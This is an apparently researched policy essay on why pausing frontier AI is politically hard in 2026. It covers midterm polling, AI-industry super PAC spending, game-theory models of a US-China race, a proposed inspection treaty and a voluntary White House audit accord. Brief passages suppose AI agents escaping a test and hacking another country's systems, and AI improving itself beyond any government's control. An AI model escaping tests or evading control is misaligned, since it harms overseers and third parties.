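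The model helps explain why transparency rules are easier to pass. Suppose a politician loses 0.2 points and wins one point by passing a disclosure law, which lowers the risk of disaster only from 2% to 1.9%. Suppose too that after a disaster, a politician who had passed the law would lose 30 points instead of 50. The expected loss from blame falls from 1 point to 0.57, so the politician gains about 1.2 points overall, even though the risk has barely changed.

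Disclosure can still help make a later pause possible. In the pacing model, companies find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress, and audits could provide that information. But politicians may stop at disclosure, having already protected themselves from most of the blame.

The European Union both delayed and added AI rules in 2026. According to the National Law Review, a law that took effect in July postponed the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the delay didn't directly affect the pace of frontier training. The same law banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Voters can easily picture the victims of such material, but few people know when a risk assessment has saved them from an unfair hiring system. The delay had causes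 besides electoral politics, however. The European Commission, which proposed it, isn't directly elected and argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

Restraint is also more attractive to politicians when it protects an organised group. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, while letting therapists use them for administrative work. The ban may make patients safer, and it protects licensed therapists, who have professional associations to speak for them, from a cheap competitor. A pause in frontier training would also protect some workers, but they would find it harder to know whose jobs it had saved.

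The strongest local demand for restraint may come from people who live near data centres. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* reports that the spread of data centres into small towns has caused concern across party lines and helped make AI a major election-year issue. Residents can hear the cooling fans and see their electricity bills, so they don't need to imagine a future disaster. A local official who blocks a data centre can remove the whole nuisance before the next election, which makes both f and q close to one. But the company can still train frontier models if it builds the same data centre in the next county.

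## Voters and campaign money in the 2026 US midterms

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Americans chose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Two groups that got most of their money from the AI industry spent more than $100 million to influence the results. Politicians who support a pause could face attacks from groups like these when they seek re-election. The elections give some evidence about whether politicians have more to fear from voters worried about AI or from rich donors.

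### What people say about AI rules

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of imaginary AI regulations and asked which one they preferred. The regulations varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

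People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The gaps for the other two features were about a quarter as large. The preference for safety was especially strong in the United States, Britain and Germany, and it did not depend on whether people leaned left or right. In China it was too weak to be statistically significant. Americans also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

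The experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and it shows which kind of regulation people prefer. It didn't measure what they would give up for safety, so it can't tell us whether they would accept the drawbacks of a pause.

National polls found similar worries. In March 2026, 57% of registered voters told NBC News that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the opposite, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). In an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of adults said AI was bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% of the adults polled saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. By election day, two thirds of voters in NBC's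 exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Opinion of AI may have worsened during the year, but the polls used different questions and sampled different groups, so they can't show by how much.

UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports that in a CNBC poll, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules for it, and 32% wanted development to continue. Some of the 52% may have mainly wanted the rules. Support for a pause could fall once opponents campaign on its downsides.

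The wording of a poll question can greatly change the answer. When NBC asked which party was better at handling AI, only 20% chose the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, because most people said neither was good or they were about the same. In an April poll described in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Many voters have no strong view of either party on AI, but the Fox result taken alone could suggest that nearly everyone trusts one of them.

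### How much AI mattered on election day

According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* probably describes the same result, but as a finding about AI data centres. If so, the 56% includes people who were worried about their electricity bills and had no opinion on frontier AI.

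Voters could also call more than one issue a major factor. About nine in ten named government corruption, and about as many named the cost of living, CBS News reports. AI was therefore important to many voters but well behind the leading issues. When CNN asked voters for their single most important issue, 39% chose the economy, 32% democracy and 14% immigration, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Health care, foreign policy and crime made up the remaining 15%, so AI probably wasn't an option.

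Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures that restricted data centres, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban in Ohio. Survey researchers reported in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* that 65% of the 1,000 adults they polled in August opposed data centres in their community. Asked for their reasons, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, so many people who voted against a data centre might not support a pause in training.

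The researchers also found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote for Democrats, after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But the Democrats had other advantages. Only 38% of voters approved of President Trump, and CBS News describes the election as a referendum on him in which people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. The results therefore can't show that worry about AI decided the election, though they do show that candidates could campaign against data centres and win, as Sherrod Brown did in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas.

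### Two networks with AI money

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Instead it pays for its own advertisements, text messages and letters. Super PACs have to disclose their donors, but those donors can include nonprofits that don't have to disclose their own.

Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Its main donors are OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that Leading the Future passed most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

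Public First began a few months later as a rival. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run it. According to HR NEWS, it wants frontier AI companies to be more transparent, supports export controls on advanced chips and opposes preemption. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, funds super PACs for each party. Scripps News reports that about half of the nonprofit's $80 million came from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money on the condition that it not be spent on elections, though such a gift can free other donations for campaigning. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money.

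| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit's early count, and Public First supplied its own spending total. Federal filings support lower figures. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the gap may be spending on state races, which the tracker would not count, such as the more than $2 million that Leading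 the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

Both networks ran ads that never mentioned AI. Koltai found that Leading the Future's money paid for an ad in Utah praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another in Texas calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also ran ads for and against Trump depending on the audience. Many voters who saw these ads would not have known that AI policy was at stake, so their votes are weak evidence of their views on it. The winning candidates, however, could easily find out who had helped them.

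### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who was retiring. Democrats win the district easily, so the winner of their primary would effectively be its next representative. Leading the Future named Bores its first target and spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

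On 23 June Bores lost to another member of the Assembly, Micah Lasher, by about 39% to 35%. Jack Schlossberg came third with 11%. Lasher had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and HR NEWS reports that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. That brings spending by these outside groups to about $18 million against Bores or for Lasher, and $15 million for Bores. Nobody can tell whether Leading the Future's ads decided the race, because the two sides spent similar amounts and Lasher was well connected.

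The result also did little to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. Some observers thought the ads had helped Bores by letting him run as an opponent of the AI industry. Bores told The Intercept that "their spending really served to elevate the issue of AI."

Leading the Future won, but it lost further funding from two donors. OpenAI employees objected strongly to its campaign, and Brockman backed out of giving it another $25 million. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

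### What win rates leave out

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won at least 85% of their races for Congress, while those backed by Public First won 59%. But a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who would win anyway. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. It can expect about 41 wins out of 48 even if its spending has no effect on the results.

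*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and a model for Leading the Future. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

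Leading the Future also spent its general election money mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her campaign, and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The loss doesn't prove that the money hurt her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the money arrived in the final weeks, when the seat already looked endangered. Donors often spend most on candidates in trouble, which can make campaign money look less effective than it is.

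Most of the AI money went to primaries, where it probably had more influence. In a 2018 article, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom Americans voted for in general elections, but they found effects in primaries, where voters can't just choose their usual party. The group Leading the Future also considered primaries a better place to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

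Winning a primary in a safe seat can put an ally in Congress for years, but the candidate may not remain one. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future spent heavily on him. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat whom the group praised for opposing MAGA, called for "federal guardrails" after winning.

### Whether money changes policy

Researchers have found less evidence that campaign contributions change how members of Congress vote than many people expect. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of this question. In roughly three quarters of the cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the effect donors would want. Many of the studies could not rule out that donors give to politicians who already agree with them.

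Donations seem to help people get meetings. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local campaign donors. They randomly chose which offices would learn that the visitors were donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when their office had this information. A meeting gives a company an early chance to object to part of a bill, though it doesn't guarantee a vote.

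Lobbying tends to be better at preventing change than at causing it. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy on most of these issues stayed the same over the four years studied, and the side with more money did not reliably win. Opponents of a pause would have an advantage because they only need to keep the law as it is.

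Political spending can be worth the money even when its effect is small. In a 2016 study of energy bills, the economist Karam Kang estimated that lobbying changed a bill's chance of becoming law only very slightly, yet brought companies an average return of more than 130%. The same could easily be true for AI. If a pause would cost the industry $50 billion, lowering its chance of becoming law by just over 0.1 percentage points would justify spending $54 million. An effect that small would be impossible to detect in election results.

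### Frightening the legislators who never become targets

The threat of campaign spending could also influence legislators. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future sought to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out" on AI safety. The group could consider one expensive attack a success if it frightened a hundred legislators away from AI regulation, though there would be no record of the bills they would otherwise have written.

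The economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan developed a version of this idea in a 2013 article, *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. In their model, an interest group can win a politician's support by threatening to fund an opponent, so the group's visible donations are only a small part of its influence. The model predicts that groups seeking narrow favours will give mostly to candidates who are sure to win, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Leading the Future's donations in safe seats fit the pattern, although the group could equally be trying to improve its win rate.

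An example with invented numbers shows how such a threat could work. A group can afford to attack five legislators, and each attack lowers its target's chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring a strict AI bill appeals to voters and raises a legislator's chance by one point. A lone sponsor is certain to be attacked and expects a net loss of nine points. If 100 legislators sponsor the bill, each has only a 5% chance of being attacked, so the expected loss is half a point, which is less than the one-point gain. Sponsors break even when there are 50 of them.

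This is another stag hunt, and public worry lowers the number of sponsors needed. If sponsoring the bill won four points instead of one, 13 sponsors would be enough. If support from a rival group halved the damage from each attack, any number above 25 would be enough. Public First offered Bores this kind of support. He still lost, but other legislators could see that a target would not have to face Leading the Future alone.

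The midterms probably weakened the threat that industry campaign money poses to legislators. In 2024 Fairshake claimed credit for removing Sherrod Brown from the Senate, and his defeat became a warning to others. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out, but he won. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them and that their losses have greatly reduced it. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, both authors of state AI laws, also won House seats with Public First's help. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

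Fear of super PACs is hard to measure, though, and a few bold candidates are weak evidence about everyone who stayed quiet. There would be better evidence that the fear had faded if, in the new Congress, members whose seats a super PAC could threaten became as willing to sponsor AI bills as members whose seats were safe from it.

Even a bolder Congress would find it hard to pass legislation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. This helps the industry block new restrictions, but also makes it harder for Leading the Future to get the national law it wants. If neither network can get 60 votes, states will keep much of their power to regulate AI, which is closer to what Public First wants.

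Neither network made a pause its main demand. Leading the Future wants fewer restrictions, and Public First's aims would let companies keep training stronger models if they were open about the risks. About half of registered voters told CNBC they wanted a pause, but candidates who agreed could not rely on either network for support.

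## How rivalry between states feeds the race between companies

A US law could make every American company pause at once, so that none had to fear falling behind the others. They would still fear falling behind Chinese companies, and so would the politicians voting on the law. A government that expects a foreign rival to keep going is in the same position as a company that expects a competitor to, and it may refuse to restrict its own companies for that reason.

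Companies use this fear when they oppose rules. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued that limits on training with copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in August 2026 Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Officials talk the same way, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to reach AGI.

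Such statements can feed the race they describe. They give Chinese officials a reason to spend more on AI, and American companies can cite that spending when they ask Congress not to regulate them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy, concluded that people and companies linked to the United States had almost entirely created the story that China is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. That doesn't settle whether China is racing, because a company can also profit from a true claim. The US government has not always acted as if a small lead will decide everything. It has let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

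### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, models this rivalry as a game between two countries. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives the larger payoff, and the other receives a smaller one from using the technology later.

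If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost, c, which stands for the danger of a rushed AGI. A country's expected payoffs are:

- Both hold back: 0.5A + 0.5B
- It accelerates alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- It holds back alone: xA + (1 − x)B − c
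- Both accelerate: 0.5A + 0.5B − c

Accelerating raises a country's expected share of the prize by G = (0.5 − x)(A − B). If G is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. G is then 0.3 × 80, or 24.

| c | Both hold back | Accelerates alone | Holds back alone | Both accelerate | Kind of game |
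|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 26 | 50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 | 60 | 34 | −14 | 10 | Stag hunt |

In the stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is at least G/c. This threshold is 48% when c is 50 and 24% when c is 100.

Two of the model's assumptions matter a lot. First, one country develops AGI whatever they both do, so "holding back" means building it more carefully, and the model has no outcome that represents a lasting pause, in which nobody builds it. Second, a single accelerating country causes all of c, and a second one adds nothing. A country that faces a racing rival therefore always gains G by racing too, however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies could change if two racing countries were more dangerous than one.

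In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. As in the pacing model, each can agree to hold back and threaten to race forever if the other cheats. Ignoring any gains before AGI, cheating benefits a country only if AGI arrives before its rival reacts. If the chance of that is q, the cheat has an expected gain of qG and a loss of c, so the agreement can hold when c is larger than qG.

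When c is 10 and G is 24, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but an agreement can hold if q is below about 42%. Quick detection can therefore sustain an agreement between countries that would otherwise race. This calculation leaves out the extra revenue that faster development probably earns before AGI arrives, which would make cheating more attractive.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

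*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence in which only the winner's precautions matter, dropping the assumption that one racing country causes all the danger. A state that pauses makes its AI completely safe, while a state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

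Racing also gives a state a head start. The value of the head start depends on σ, which measures how uncertain the technology is. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and let k be 0.15/σ. The model gives two thresholds:

- The state will pause alongside a rival that pauses if C is at least W(1 − e⁻ᵏ)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1.
- It will pause even against a rival that races if C is at least 0.85W(eᵏ − 1)(1 − P)/0.15 − 1.

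If two states are equal (P = 0.5), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, racing against a paused rival would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Here k is 1.5, and the first threshold is 0.777 × 0.5/0.15 − 1, or about 1.6. The second is about 8.9. The states can agree to pause once a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9 times, each would pause without any agreement.

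| Two equal states | Pauses if its rival does | Pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30%, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

More uncertainty makes pausing easier because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race. When uncertainty (σ) is 0.2, racing alone raises the chance of winning only to 68%.

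A state that is behind must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will pause. Suppose σ is 0.1, the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states paused or both raced. With C at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard takes the risk because it would otherwise probably lose and get nothing. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

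The leader still does better by pausing. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if both states race, but about 6% if the leader pauses and the laggard races, because only a win by the laggard is dangerous. So one state's pause can make both safer even when the other takes advantage of it, though the leader becomes much more likely to lose.

The model may overstate the benefits of a moratorium. In it, a pause removes all danger and one of the states still ends up with a safe superintelligence, but a real pause could last for decades without achieving that. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These steps show that governments took the danger seriously enough to study it, which is a much weaker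 commitment than stopping their own companies.

### Whether racing makes the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets a payoff of 3 if both show restraint. They argue that two of the other payoffs are too high.

The value of a mutual race is cut from 2 to 1 because a race creates several separate dangers. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, someone could use it to seize power, or a country could start a war to stop its rival from getting it. AI might also help find an enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles. A country that feared losing its weapons in a first strike would be more likely to launch them in a crisis. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of capability before a stronger system replaces it.

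The value assigned to racing alone drops from 4 to 3 because coming first may not bring lasting dominance. A country might need to be many steps ahead to overpower another, and its rival could steal its models, train on their outputs or sabotage its data centres. If AI started improving itself very quickly, the lead might grow, but so would the chance that no government controlled the result.

With these changes, a country gets 3 if its rival holds back, whether or not it races itself. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So the new payoffs alone don't remove the reason to race, because racing is never worse than holding back, and sometimes better, when the rival's choice is fixed.

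The argument therefore also depends on the claim that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival will race with 90% probability if the United States does. Racing is then worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.2. Holding back is worth more if it lowers that probability below 60%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact payoffs, but the calculation shows how much holding back must influence the rival for their argument to work.

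A country that isn't yet racing is probably easier to influence. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models. In 2026 *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found that China was not obviously acting as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first. But the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A government could also have a secret project that its public behaviour doesn't reveal.

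### The case for staying ahead

The argument for racing is strongest if AI can automate AI research, because a lead of a few months could then turn into better weapons. The leading state might find its rival's hidden missile launchers, or build defences that make the rival's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But a government might not accept even a 10% chance of losing its deterrent.

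Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead would also make AI safer. A country six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still finish first, while a country in a close race doesn't have the time. The leader could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a larger lead gives the winner more room for caution. However, the plan works only if the leading government chooses to use its lead for safety work and its rival neither catches up nor attacks in the meantime.

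Cheating on a pause could be hard to detect because inspectors can't count ideas for training AI more efficiently the way they count missiles. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two thirds each year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so a secret project would need fewer chips every year to reach the same capability. Researchers sometimes make much larger leaps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years of progress at once.

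A treaty can stop companies from releasing new open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Developers in other countries could keep improving those copies after the United States and China had paused development. The treaty proposal estimates that if the two countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

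These are good reasons for the United States not to rely on an unchecked promise from China. They are weaker reasons to race, because stolen models, published weights and cheaper training also help the side that is behind catch up. If a lead is that easy to lose, racing achieves less than its supporters hope. The case for racing depends on a lead lasting long enough to use, and on a rival being able to build one in secret.

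### The rivalry in late 2026

The proposal estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that gap still held, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up about a quarter of it, and a year-long pause by every US company would last twice as long as the gap. The estimate is old for such a fast-moving field, and a comparison of released models could miss stronger unreleased ones.

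China restricts its own AI companies in some ways. Since August 2023 it has required them to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. These rules mainly concern the content AI produces, so they show that the Chinese government can control its AI companies but not that it wants them to slow down. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates on the frontier. If so, a pause at the frontier might harm China less than American supporters and opponents of a pause assume, because China could keep deploying existing models.

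The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed later that month on regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called them simply an AI dialogue in its statement.

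In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims of a new US-China dialogue on AI. The two governments would share ways of testing advanced models before release, keep "human judgment firmly in command", and warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences. He planned to advance the talks when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around a summit on 18 and 19 November, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

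None of these aims would limit how fast either country develops AI. The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese computer system, a quick warning might persuade China that it was not under attack. But each government would decide what to report, so neither could use the channel to verify that the other was keeping a promise to pause.

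### A treaty with inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction, drafted one of the most detailed treaty proposals. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept using existing AI.

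The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid a new run of that size.

To check compliance, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Governments would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblower tips and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, they would need two years to reach the upper limit, but only about a week to reach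 the lower one.

Inspectors would work inside the monitored buildings and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of this checking.

The treaty would also restrict research, because more efficient training would eventually make its limits on computation ineffective. If the computation needed to train a model kept falling by two thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. By the proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

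The coalition would refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions or disrupt a dangerous project. But a member could leave openly and start training with the chips it already had. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay that member by a decade or more, but people would lose much of the AI they already use. The proposal instead keeps the chips and relies on other countries to react quickly.

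The proposal acknowledges that governments lack the political will for the full treaty and suggests beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US–China dialogue could be a first step. The full treaty would end the United States' lead and might expose secrets to inspectors, so it would appeal mainly to governments that already thought the danger was very large.

Countries could also try to restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that each country should be ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time, but they worry that if data centres became too secure to hack, the only remaining threat might be a missile strike on a country with nuclear weapons. This approach also needs good information about the rival, because a country might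 attack a data centre it had wrongly identified.

### Beliefs that change the game

The RAND example, with G at 24, shows how beliefs about danger and detection combine. The columns give q, the chance that AGI arrives before a country can react to its rival's cheating.

| Believed cost of a rushed AGI, c | q = 100% | q = 50% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 10 | Both race | Both race | Agreement can hold |
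| 30 | Agreement can hold | Agreement can hold | Agreement can hold |

If both governments think the danger is small, inspections don't help, because each would rather race even if it knew the other would react quickly. If they think the danger is moderate, whether an agreement holds depends on how well they can detect violations. If they think the danger is high enough, an agreement can hold even with poor detection, but they still need to trust each other.

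A government will pause regardless of what its rival does only if it believes that its own racing adds to the danger. The RAND model rules this out by assumption. Roussel and colleagues allow it, but in their main case for equal states, a government would pause regardless of its rival only if a catastrophe were almost nine times as bad as winning is good.

Both governments also have to hold these beliefs at the same time. As with firms A and B, if either one dismisses the danger, both will race. Shared tests of dangerous capabilities could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which is probably the most useful thing the new dialogue could do for a future pause.

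Beliefs about the prize also matter. If AGI brought military dominance and A − B were ten times as large, G would be 240. A government that put the danger at 30 would then race unless q was below 12.5%. AI that improved itself very quickly could raise both G and q. Two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger and still race, because both believed that whoever moved first would win before the other could respond.

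## Measures that would change the incentives

To slow the race, a measure has to reduce what a company or government gains by going faster. Most of the safety measures that AI companies adopted in the autumn of 2026 try to make fast development less dangerous without reducing that gain.

### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits.

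1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

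The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but for now a company that ignores them faces no penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish test results.

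In Gan's model of three laboratories, the accord would not slow the race at all, because each laboratory could still choose how much of its compute to use for capability research and would gain as much as before by speeding up.

Audits might still push laboratories to do more safety work. To see how much this could achieve, Gan models a case in which every laboratory must spend more of its compute on safety but can still choose its research share.

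| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The laboratories speed up as they become safer because a delay then removes less danger. The model's equations imply that if they had kept research at 50%, spending 25% on safety would have lowered the risk to about 46%. Speeding up therefore cancels about a quarter of the benefit of that spending.

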